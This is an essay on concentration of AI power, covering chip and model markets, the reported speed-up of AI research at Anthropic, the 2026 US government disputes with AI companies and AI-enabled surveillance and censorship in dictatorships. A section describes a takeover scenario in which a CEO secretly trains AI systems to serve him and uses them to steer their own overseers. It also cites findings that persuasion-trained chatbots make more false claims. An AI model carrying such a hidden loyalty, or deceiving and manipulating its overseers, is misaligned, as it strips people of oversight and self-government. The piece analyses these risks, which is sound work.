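The high scores for chips and materials don't mean that anyone has monopolised AI. ASML, a Dutch company, sells its machines to chipmakers and doesn't train frontier models. But suppliers like ASML have leverage over everyone who does, and Akimitsu shows that it comes less from raising prices than from withholding supplies. If gallium made up 0.1% of a chip's cost, doubling its price would raise that cost by only 0.1%, but a manufacturer with no gallium might be unable to make the chip at all. A state already has this kind of leverage, since China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales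 to the United States in 2024.

Frontier model releases are much more concentrated by country than by developer. Akimitsu calculates an HHI of only about 490 for 2025 when counting releases by organisation. Counted by country, the HHI rises from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, although the 2026 figure covers only 23 models released by July. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in 2025, and American ones released 68. Both governments have reason to keep their own developers in business, so a single company would find it much easier to dominate one country than the world.

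### How close the leading companies are

The leading models are currently very close in quality. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of the index in November 2026. A month earlier, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166, which matched Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and brought Google closer to the lead than it had been since February (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

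Models with similar overall scores can differ a lot on particular jobs. SemiAnalysis's GDPx tests models on 206 tasks from fields such as law, biology and chip design. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) found a similar split in an earlier pair of models. Different companies could therefore end up dominating different industries, at least while no model is best at everything.

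Open-weight models also limit what the leaders can charge. For each of the best open-weight models, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the date when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gaps show no clear trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart put the lag at six to seven months.

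Kimi is also cheap. Its developer, Moonshot, charges $10 per million output tokens (word fragments), half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A company that tried to double its prices, as the imaginary Halden did, would lose many customers to models like Kimi.

Cloutier and colleagues discuss investors' worry that models will become a commodity, leaving every producer with thin profits. That would be good for customers in the short run, but it could also reduce the number of producers. In the earlier example, a company charging just above the $50 cost of serving a customer would never recover the $5 billion it spent on development. Companies with other income, such as Google, could bear the losses longer than companies that sell only AI. Strong competition today is therefore poor evidence that many competitors will survive.

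Another reason for caution is that these comparisons cover only models the public can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A company that used its best system only for its own research could be much further ahead than these comparisons show.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

The best evidence about what happens inside a company comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining data on unreleased models. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main measurement as 1.9 times the earlier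 pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Most of the tasks have clear right answers, so the speed-up may be smaller in messier work. Readers also can't check much of the case, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could speed up other developers. If Anthropic is right, its lead depends partly on secrets that a rival could learn.

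At twice the old speed, a three-month lead equals six months of progress at the earlier pace. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times, which would make the lead equal to about four or nine months. All of these are far short of the 30 months in the example, and a rival could probably tolerate being behind by any of them.

The speed-up would matter more if only one company had it. If Anthropic had doubled its pace in October 2025 and OpenAI had not, Anthropic would have gained a year of progress at the old rate on OpenAI by October 2026. The near tie in November suggests that OpenAI either sped up too or started with a large hidden lead. Private models make this less certain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's acceleration is clear only when its unreleased models are included, and comparable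 data on OpenAI's are not public.

Whether leads will widen also depends on what caused the faster progress. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, arguing that Anthropic would have had good reason to expand the compute it uses for experiments at the same time. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress depends on research labour, human or AI, and on this compute:

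progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With the same compute, doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times as much labour. If compute doubles too, twice the labour is enough.

If Tadepalli is right, a rival with enough money could buy much of the same acceleration, and the industry would probably narrow to the few companies that can afford the compute. If METR's estimate is closer to the truth, the advantage would go more to whichever company has the best AI for its own researchers. That advantage would be harder for rivals to buy, because the company could refuse to sell access to its model.

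Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers roughly tenfold to double overall progress. This is partly due to diminishing returns, since faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. On this view, AI's help has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra still thinks the acceleration could compound very quickly, since better models would supply that help, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it within the next year. If it did compound, the lead-time example would become much more realistic, though the example assumes a tenfold speed-up in overall progress, five times what METR measured.

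### What competition authorities have done

Authorities have had their clearest success in stopping an ordinary takeover. In 2020 the chip company Nvidia agreed to buy Arm, a British firm whose chip designs many of Nvidia's competitors use. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued to stop the purchase in December 2021, while regulators in Britain and the EU were also investigating it, and Nvidia gave up two months later.

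Partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers have been much harder to challenge. Merger law generally asks whether one company has gained control or significant influence over another, and these deals combine a minority stake with a computing contract. After reviewing Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI for more than a year, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in March 2025 that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of its commercial policy, so the CMA couldn't open a full merger investigation. In 2024 the CMA also found that it lacked grounds to investigate Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. The European Commission also concluded that Microsoft had not acquired control of OpenAI.

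Companies can also absorb a competitor without buying it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, and paid to license its models. The CMA decided it could treat this as a merger but cleared it, because Inflection had been a weak competitor. The European Commission dropped its review after a court ruling limited its power to examine deals below the usual size thresholds.

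In January 2025 the FTC's staff published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the developers had agreed to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services, and that some investors gained access to sensitive technical and business information. The study imposed no obligations, but the staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to switch partners and for other start-ups to get compute.

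Authorities have had more effect by regulating how dominant companies behave. After winning its search case against Google, the US Justice Department asked the court to make Google sell its Chrome browser. The judge refused in September 2025, partly because AI chatbots had become a new source of competition. But he barred Google from exclusive distribution deals, including for its Gemini app, and ordered it to share some search data with qualified rivals, which can include AI companies. The government had filed the case in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT's release, and Google appealed in January 2026.

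Temporary orders can work much faster. In October 2025, Meta announced that it would bar other companies' general-purpose AI chatbots from WhatsApp's business service. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta in December to suspend the new terms while its investigation continued, and Meta then exempted Italian phone numbers from the ban. The European Commission also opened a case in December, and told Meta in February 2026 that it intended to impose temporary measures too.

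## Could a dominant AI company overrule a government?

Italy's order to Meta worked because Meta obeyed it. A company could overrule a government if it could safely refuse such orders or prevent the government from issuing them. Companies already have some political influence through campaign money, government contracts and control over what people read. An AI company with a large enough lead might also have technology that the state cannot match, which no company has today.

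### Money, contracts and news

AI companies and their investors have begun to spend heavily on politics. In August 2025, backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, committed more than $100 million to Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict regulation of AI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports safety rules. Some of this spending cancels out as long as the companies disagree, but a monopoly would have no rival AI company funding the other side.

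OpenSecrets estimates that the 2024 US federal elections cost about $16 billion in total, which a company earning $500 billion a year could cover with twelve days' profit. But campaign money often fails. Michael Bloomberg spent about $1 billion on the 2020 Democratic presidential primaries and won only American Samoa. Much of the AI industry wanted a ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop it. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that the industry had also bet heavily on President Trump's hands-off approach to AI before his administration proposed vetting new models.

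Governments find it harder to refuse a supplier they cannot replace. In June 2025, Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's federal contracts during a quarrel with its head, Elon Musk. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire its Dragon spacecraft, which NASA relied on to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, but he withdrew the threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials then reviewed the contracts and concluded that they couldn't do without most of them. SpaceX kept its contracts but gained no say over policy.

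An AI supplier could become this hard to replace in many ministries at once. By early 2026, the American armed forces had come close to depending on one supplier. Anthropic was then the only AI company cleared for confidential military use, according to DW.

Companies that distribute news can also put pressure on a government through its voters. Facebook blocked news in Australia in February 2021 to resist a proposed law that would have made it pay publishers, and restored it about a week later, after the government agreed to amend the law. Australians could see who had removed the news, but an AI company could apply pressure in ways that are harder to notice, for instance by changing how its assistant answers questions about a bill. This would matter more if everyone used the same assistant.

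### Defending a state with the company's own AI

Cotra argues that a large capability lead could make a government's dependence on one company far more dangerous. She reasons that just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars, people will increasingly need AI to defend themselves against AI. Software developers already use it to find and fix flaws before attackers can exploit them. Auditors may need it to catch fraud that runs too fast for humans to follow, and police may need drones to stop assassins who use drones. Eventually, every country's armed forces would rely on AI for protection from other countries' AI.

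A government in this position could still buy from several companies and use one company's model to check another's. An intelligence explosion might take that option away by making the leading company's AI so much better than the others that neither human institutions nor rival models could defend anyone against it. If that company were Anthropic, the government would have to rely on Claude for protection against Claude. If Claude had learned to obey Anthropic's chief executive over the normal chain of command, Cotra writes, it would be as though foreign double agents ran the whole government. The company might also keep its best system to itself and use it to develop weapons that could threaten the US military.

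The least certain step is the claim that weaker systems would be useless for defence. This is plausible for software, where a weaker model may miss hidden flaws that a stronger one has planted, but less plausible for physical defence. An official can order a power station to disconnect a data centre without having a better model than the company's, and a new weapon has to be built and tested, which takes time and may attract attention. A cyberattack is probably more worrying because it doesn't require a factory.

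Cotra stresses that this depends on how quickly AI improves. For now, the leading companies are close enough together that a government could defend itself with the second-best model.

### A takeover through secret loyalty

A chief executive might also gain control of the state without open conflict. Alex Kastner's 2025 scenario for the AI Futures Project, *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, describes in detail how this could happen. It assumes that AI developers can give their systems the goals they intend, that nobody can reliably check what goals a system has, that one company is well ahead of all others, and that its chief executive wants power. The first two assumptions are in tension, as the scenario's introduction acknowledges, because it is hard to instil a goal if you can't tell whether you have succeeded.

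The story begins in July 2027 at a fictional company called OpenBrain, where AI already does most of the research. The chief executive expects the government to step in soon and fears that officials will push him aside. In August he secretly has the company's AI systems trained to serve him, and each generation passes this loyalty on to the next. The president then sets up an oversight committee and takes away the chief executive's special access, but it is too late because the committee takes advice from the AI it is supposed to oversee.

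In 2028 the government merges the rival American projects into OpenBrain's to stay ahead of China. The AI spreads through the economy, the armed forces and social media, where it quietly improves the reputation of OpenBrain's chief executive. A politician close to him wins the presidential election and makes him an adviser. He could stage a coup but doesn't need to. He gradually replaces the president's other advisers with his own people, until foreign diplomats negotiate with him first and the president only attends the ceremony afterwards.

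The scenario resembles the Apex case from 80,000 Hours, in which a company also directs its overseers through the advice they receive, but here one man holds the power without his fellow executives knowing. Kastner's colleagues put the chance of a chief executive becoming dictator at 2% to 20% if AI itself does not take over.

One reader of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* on the forum LessWrong doubted that subtle influence over public opinion could achieve so much. They guessed, with low confidence, that it would raise the odds of a dictatorship at most tenfold, for example from one in 1,000 to about one in 100. This is a fair criticism of the part about social media, but the plot relies at least as much on controlling the advice that officials receive. A few dozen officials who all consult the same trusted adviser may be easier to steer than an electorate.

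Founders of AI companies have worried about this too. In 2017, when Elon Musk wanted control of OpenAI, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever objected in an email to any structure in which "you could become a dictator if you chose to". The email became public in Musk's later lawsuit against the company.

The AI Futures Project also thinks a suitably concerned government should be able to prevent such a takeover, and more easily than it could prevent AI from developing goals of its own. It recommends early transparency rules, followed by tamper-proof oversight of everyone who works at the leading companies.

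### What a government can do first

The main objection to these stories is that states are much better at coercion than companies. Courts can freeze a company's bank accounts, police can arrest its executives, and the state can send in the army if all else fails. A frontier AI company also depends on things it cannot hide or quickly move. Its data centres occupy large sites and can use as much electricity as a city, and its chips come from a few suppliers whose exports governments already control.

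Governments have used such powers against very rich people. Russian police arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then the country's richest man, in 2003, and the state broke up his oil company, Yukos. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the largest ever, two days before trading was due to start. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised the regulators in a speech the month before.

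Timing also favours the state. A company hoping to escape government control would have to appear obedient until it was ready, and would lose if officials acted against it even once before then. But a democratic government might act more slowly than authoritarian ones like Russia and China because it needs legal grounds.

The US government acted quickly in June 2026. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person could have access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The government had never before applied export controls to AI models in this way. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying, although its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected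 that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a minor way around the model's safeguards, and that other companies' models could find the same software flaws without any such workaround. S&P Global (2026) reports that a senior Commerce official told Congress in July that no other agency had reviewed the order.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to search for its own security flaws, report malicious use and coordinate future launches with the government, according to Steptoe.

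In June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed to the request, though it said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default (RANE, 2026). It released the model to the public on 9 July, after the Commerce Department had tested it.

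Both companies gave way within days, although no law had been written for the purpose. Heath (2026) argues in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that Trump's June executive order on AI relies on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking. Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* and notes that the administration has not published its rules. In a reply to Cotra, a reader called Linch predicted that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state, with the executive branch controlling releases and even the values that AI is trained to follow. The June events fit Linch's prediction better than Cotra's, but neither company tried to refuse, so we can't tell from these events what a defiant company could have done.

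### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic refused a demand from the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a full account of the dispute. Anthropic's terms had always barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, because it considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous killing and thought lawmakers had not anticipated what AI surveillance could do when they wrote existing law.

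On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until 5 pm on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on the 26th. At 3:47 pm on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

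More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and the company feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the measures stayed in place.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it and had not given the company a chance to respond first. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable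 in military operations. Lin's ruling remains in effect, and in October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it.

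Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a more careful version of this complaint for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. Thayer argues that a company may turn down the government's business, but that the military faces real uncertainty if a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful uses. Anthropic's control was limited, however, because the restrictions existed only in the contract. Lin found that the company could neither enforce them technically nor see what the department was doing with Claude. Amodei had also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

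By June the department had completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers, including OpenAI and Google, according to MeriTalk. Anthropic kept its two restrictions but lost much of its military business, so it did not come close to overruling the government. But Hegseth could dismiss Anthropic because, as he told the company, he had many other suppliers. Without them, he would have had to accept the restrictions, do without frontier AI or try to compel the company.

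### When the government might be too late

The objection is strong if the government notices the danger in time and can agree on a response. Fast progress would make both harder. In 2026, the government could tolerate taking six months to replace Claude because competing models were about as good. If AI were improving ten times faster than normal, the supplier would make five years of ordinary progress in those six months. The government would keep the models it already had, since Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a copy of Claude once the military has installed it. But a company could withhold the next version, and an old model would soon be a poor defence against new ones.

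Secrecy is probably a bigger problem than speed. The June order concerned a model already on sale, and Amazon apparently prompted the order by reporting a way around the model's safeguards, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. If Anthropic had kept the model for its own researchers, Amazon could not have tested it.

A secret loyalty would be even harder to spot. The government's lawyers raised a very similar concern in the California case, arguing that Anthropic could secretly change a model's behaviour before delivering it. Lin replied that the department and its cloud providers test every new version, and that the government had not explained why these tests would miss such a change. She also noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That was a good reason not to single out Anthropic, but it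 is little reassurance about AI suppliers in general. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao, in the other case, called the technology "a fundamental black box".

A divided government may also hesitate. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, one of his under secretaries wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly starting to use an early version of Mythos while the Pentagon was still defending its designation in court. If a company's AI is useful enough, some officials will argue against acting against it. Fear of China could strengthen their case, as it does in Kastner's scenario, where officials can't imagine giving up the best AI during a race.

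Independent courts divide power too, and in 2026 they protected a company from what one judge found to be illegal retaliation. The same protections could delay a government that had good reason to suspect a company but could not yet prove anything. Emergency powers would let the government act faster, but would also make the president harder to restrain.

All of this concerns the United States, which has the companies, most of their data centres and considerable influence over the chip supply. Most governments have none of these. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5, customers worldwide lost access to it, and their governments had no part in the decision. A Portuguese ministry that relied on the model could not have sent police to Anthropic's offices in San Francisco or cut the power to its servers. Portugal could have banned Anthropic's products in response, but it would have lost access to the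 company's other products too.

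## Does AI make repressive governments stronger?

A government can use AI against its own people without building a frontier model. Existing dictatorships mostly rely on cheaper, older tools, such as facial recognition software. China has used this software long enough for economists to measure some of its effects.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked in *AI-tocracy* whether protests lead local governments in China to buy facial recognition, and whether the technology then reduces protest. They took 9,267 protests, public demands and threats from a database of news reports for 2014 to 2020, and searched nearly three million government contracts for purchases of facial recognition. They compared prefectures, the districts below China's provinces, quarter by quarter.

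Unrest led security agencies to buy more facial recognition. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more in the next quarter. That correlation could have another cause, since a fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for software. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but has no obvious connection with police budgets. An algorithm searched 18 weather measurements for the combinations that best predicted local unrest, mainly on days when people were also protesting elsewhere in China. Unrest predicted by the weather had a larger effect on purchases, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

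It is harder to tell whether the software reduces unrest, because police buy it where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could therefore make facial recognition look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues instead measured how much unrest rose when the weather favoured protest, in places with more and less of the software. One standard deviation more facial recognition cut the rise by about a quarter, and a similar increase in software and cameras together cut it by half. Cameras alone made no difference. Neither did AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools, which suggests that the result doesn't simply reflect some local governments' liking for new technology.

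The weather is close to random, but software purchases aren't, so cities that bought a lot might also have recruited better informers, for example. The estimate of a quarter is also imprecise, and in its simplest version it only just passes a lenient test of statistical significance. The data count only unrest that reached the news, so police who got better at keeping protests out of the news would appear to have prevented them. That explanation is less likely because the economists found similar patterns for protests, demands and threats, which probably face different degrees of censorship. They don't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

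More recent research supports the main result with different data, though it shows only a correlation. Researchers used 8.2 million street-view images to map cameras across China and compared the map with 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense, but camera density alone was not reliably associated with the number of protests across a city.

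The purchases also helped the companies that sold the software. Within two years of its first contract with security agencies in a restive area, a company had released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. Many were for commercial customers. Beraja and colleagues describe a cycle in which government spending on repression funds better AI, which then makes repression easier.

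### Watching people without informers

Surveillance used to take a great many people. In *AI and democracy*, Page (2026) estimates that the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had around 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants near the end of the regime, in a country of about 16 million. At the same ratios, China would need almost 8 million employees and 17 million informants.

A language model could do much of this work cheaply. People speak roughly 16,000 words a day, or about 21,000 tokens. If a model can read a million tokens for $1, reading everything one person says would cost about two cents a day, or $8 a year. For 1.4 billion people that comes to about $11 billion a year, compared with $80 billion for 8 million employees paid $10,000 each. The $11 billion leaves out microphones, transcription and the people who act on the results. But it would pay for reading every conversation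 in the country, whereas the Stasi could follow only some people closely.

AI can most easily replace officers who listen to recordings, read letters or patrol the streets. According to Radio Free Asia's *In China, AI cameras alert police when a banner is unfurled*, the Chinese company Dahua sells an alarm that detects banners, so nobody has to watch the screens for them. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer officers a year after buying facial recognition, and that more of the new officers worked at desks.

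The Stasi also used informers to start quarrels inside opposition groups, which a camera cannot do. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), points out that the Chinese Communist Party still relies on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations. Weber (2025), in *China’s AI-Powered Surveillance State*, expects AI to reduce the Party's dependence on police officers but not to make 1.4 billion people predictable. But even a partial reduction helps a ruler, because it leaves fewer officers who could refuse an order or warn a friend.

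Surveillance may also lose some of its effect as people get used to it. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that digital surveillance makes people in China follow everyday rules because they watch themselves and one another, but that the effect weakens as they learn what they can get away with.

### Predicting dissent and punishing it

AI is much better at finding a known person than at predicting which unknown person will cause trouble. In 2019, the Moscow metro's cameras identified Nikolay Glukhin, whom the police already wanted for staging a one-man protest. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that predicting dissent across a whole population is a different kind of problem, because real opponents are so rare.

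They give the example of a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If it is 99% accurate, it will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The table shows what happens if the system wrongly flags a smaller share of innocent people.

| Innocent people flagged | False alarms in a million people | Chance that a flagged person is a real threat |
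|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 50% |

Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that better AI can't remove the trade-off between harassing innocent people and missing real opponents, but the table shows that it could make the trade-off much less severe. Cheap AI also weakens their argument that human checks would be a bottleneck. If an officer needed a day to investigate each flagged person, 10,000 alarms would keep 40 officers busy for a year, but a large team of AI agents might get through them in an afternoon. The agents would still struggle with people who have left no evidence because they haven't yet decided to protest.

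A government may also not mind the false alarms. In 2019, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published leaked documents about a police data system in Xinjiang, the region where China interned huge numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. In one week of June 2017, the system flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and detained another 706 as criminal suspects. The list was probably a terrible forecast of who would commit violence, but it let the police fill the camps quickly. False alarms restrain a regime only if it fears the anger they cause, and the Uyghurs were a small minority with few defenders in the rest of China.

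Errors matter more when the system covers everyone. During the pandemic, people in China carried a health code on their phones, and a red code could confine someone to their home without an officer ordering it. In June 2022, officials in Henan province turned the codes of 1,317 people red, many of whom were trying to reach banks that had frozen their savings. The public was furious, and Zhengzhou punished five of the officials. In November, protests against the lockdowns broke out in several cities, and in December the government abandoned most of its restrictions. Anastasopoulos and Lian see this as a typical cycle of tightening and sudden retreat. But anger at the lockdowns was probably a bigger cause of the protests than errors in the codes, and the police later tracked down some of the protesters.

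Iran's rulers used cameras to find women who broke the dress code, but many women continued to defy it. In January 2026, millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. The regime survived by shooting protesters, and Anastasopoulos and Lian say the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. The cameras had not prevented a mass uprising, and the regime still needed thousands of armed men willing to fire.

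### Language models as censors and propagandists

Censors used to search for banned keywords and pay people to check the results. Users could get round the keywords with puns and code words. Chinese users, for example, mocked the official slogan of "harmony" by writing "river crab", which sounds similar in Chinese. A language model can often work out what a post means even when it contains no banned words. In 2025, TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples for teaching a model to flag sensitive posts, including complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty. Nobody has established who built the dataset, but Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at Berkeley, called it clear evidence that the government or its affiliates want to use language models for repression. China's embassy in Washington rejected the accusations.

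Private companies do much of this censorship because Chinese law makes platforms responsible for what their users post. *AI-tocracy* (Cao, Li and Yue, 2025), a different paper from the one on protests, studies an automated censorship system that a leading Chinese internet company sells to others. A small platform can buy this service instead of employing many moderators.

Governments also control what chatbots tell people. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must undergo security reviews before launching them. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) asked Chinese and Western models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused to answer far more often, and their answers were shorter and less accurate. Users can tell from a refusal that a subject is sensitive, but they may never notice that a smooth answer is incomplete.

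AI also makes propaganda easier to write. Morgan Wack and colleagues (2025) studied a website tied to Russia that began using an OpenAI model in 2023 to rewrite articles. The site published many more articles afterwards, and readers in an experiment found them about as persuasive as the earlier ones. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with chatbots. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, but the most persuasive models tended to make more false claims.

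These experiments don't show that a dictatorship could persuade its own citizens to be loyal. The Britons had no reason to think the chatbot was working for a government, while people in a dictatorship may distrust anything that sounds official. But a ruler doesn't need to convince everyone. AI makes it cheap to flood a website with pleasant or irrelevant posts, which can bury a complaint before many people see it.

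Chatbots can help build surveillance tools too. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) describes how OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug a program for monitoring social media. The users had also drafted promotional material about sending the results to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests abroad. This suggests that repressive governments benefit from AI made in democracies, whether or not its makers approve.

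### What frightened people hide

Dictators find it hard to learn what their subjects think because people who fear punishment hide their opinions. Political scientists call this the dictator's information problem. A ruler who silences complaints is safer from open opposition but may not notice that people are getting angry until the first large protest. Officials make this worse by telling their superiors good news to protect their careers.

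The historian Yuval Harari argued in 2018 that AI might make centralisation an advantage for dictatorships. Twentieth-century dictatorships tried to collect all information in one place but couldn't process it. AI can process it, and works better with more data.

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, reply that AI will often reinforce a regime's mistakes. Suppose the police believe one ethnic group is disloyal and arrest more of its members. A model trained on arrest records will rate the group as dangerous, the police will arrest still more of them, and the new arrests will seem to confirm the prediction. This also happens in democracies, but people there can protest, sue or publish the error. In a dictatorship, the officials who could correct the system may share its prejudices, and everybody else has good reason to keep quiet.

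Farrell and colleagues also doubt that software can make officials honest. After the 2003 SARS epidemic, China built an online system for reporting diseases. When the first COVID-19 cases appeared in Wuhan, local officials didn't use it, punished a doctor who raised the alarm and kept reporting no new cases. Because Wuhan didn't send the reports, even a better algorithm in Beijing couldn't have analysed them.

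Eddie Yang, a political scientist, tested part of this argument on 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, using a company's model that rates how politically sensitive a post is. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes the results. People censor themselves, so the posts contain few examples of what they would say in a crisis, and models trained on them are poor at recognising it. Adding more Weibo posts hardly helped. Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people could speak freely, improved accuracy significantly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cautions that foreign posts are only partly useful, because people inside China use different coded language.

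*The Authoritarian Data Problem*, by Yang and Margaret Roberts, concludes that free speech in democracies helps to train the AI censors of dictatorships. Modern language models learn from a large part of the internet, including what Chinese speakers abroad write about their government, so they already have much of the material that the Weibo model lacked. Self-censorship therefore probably limits today's AI censors less than the ones Yang tested, which makes Yang's result less reassuring than it first appears.

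Surveillance also goes beyond public posts. A government that reads private messages and chatbot conversations will learn things people would never write on Weibo. People can learn to be careful in private, but hiding an opinion from every device in the house is exhausting. Harari's case is therefore stronger for finding out what individuals think now than for predicting revolts, because many people don't know whether they will join a protest until they see how many others have. Knowing what citizens think also doesn't give officials any reason to be honest about their own failures.

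The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because AI could make a regime worse at governing and still keep it in power. One reader of Farrell's post noted that the Chinese Communist Party had held power since 1949 without especially good information about public opinion, thanks to a cohesive elite and close control of the army. The party survived the famine after 1958, which killed tens of millions of people and was made much worse by false harvest reports. Being wrong can also make a dictator more dangerous to others. Farrell and colleagues suggest that Putin invaded Ukraine partly because he misjudged Ukrainian morale and his own army.

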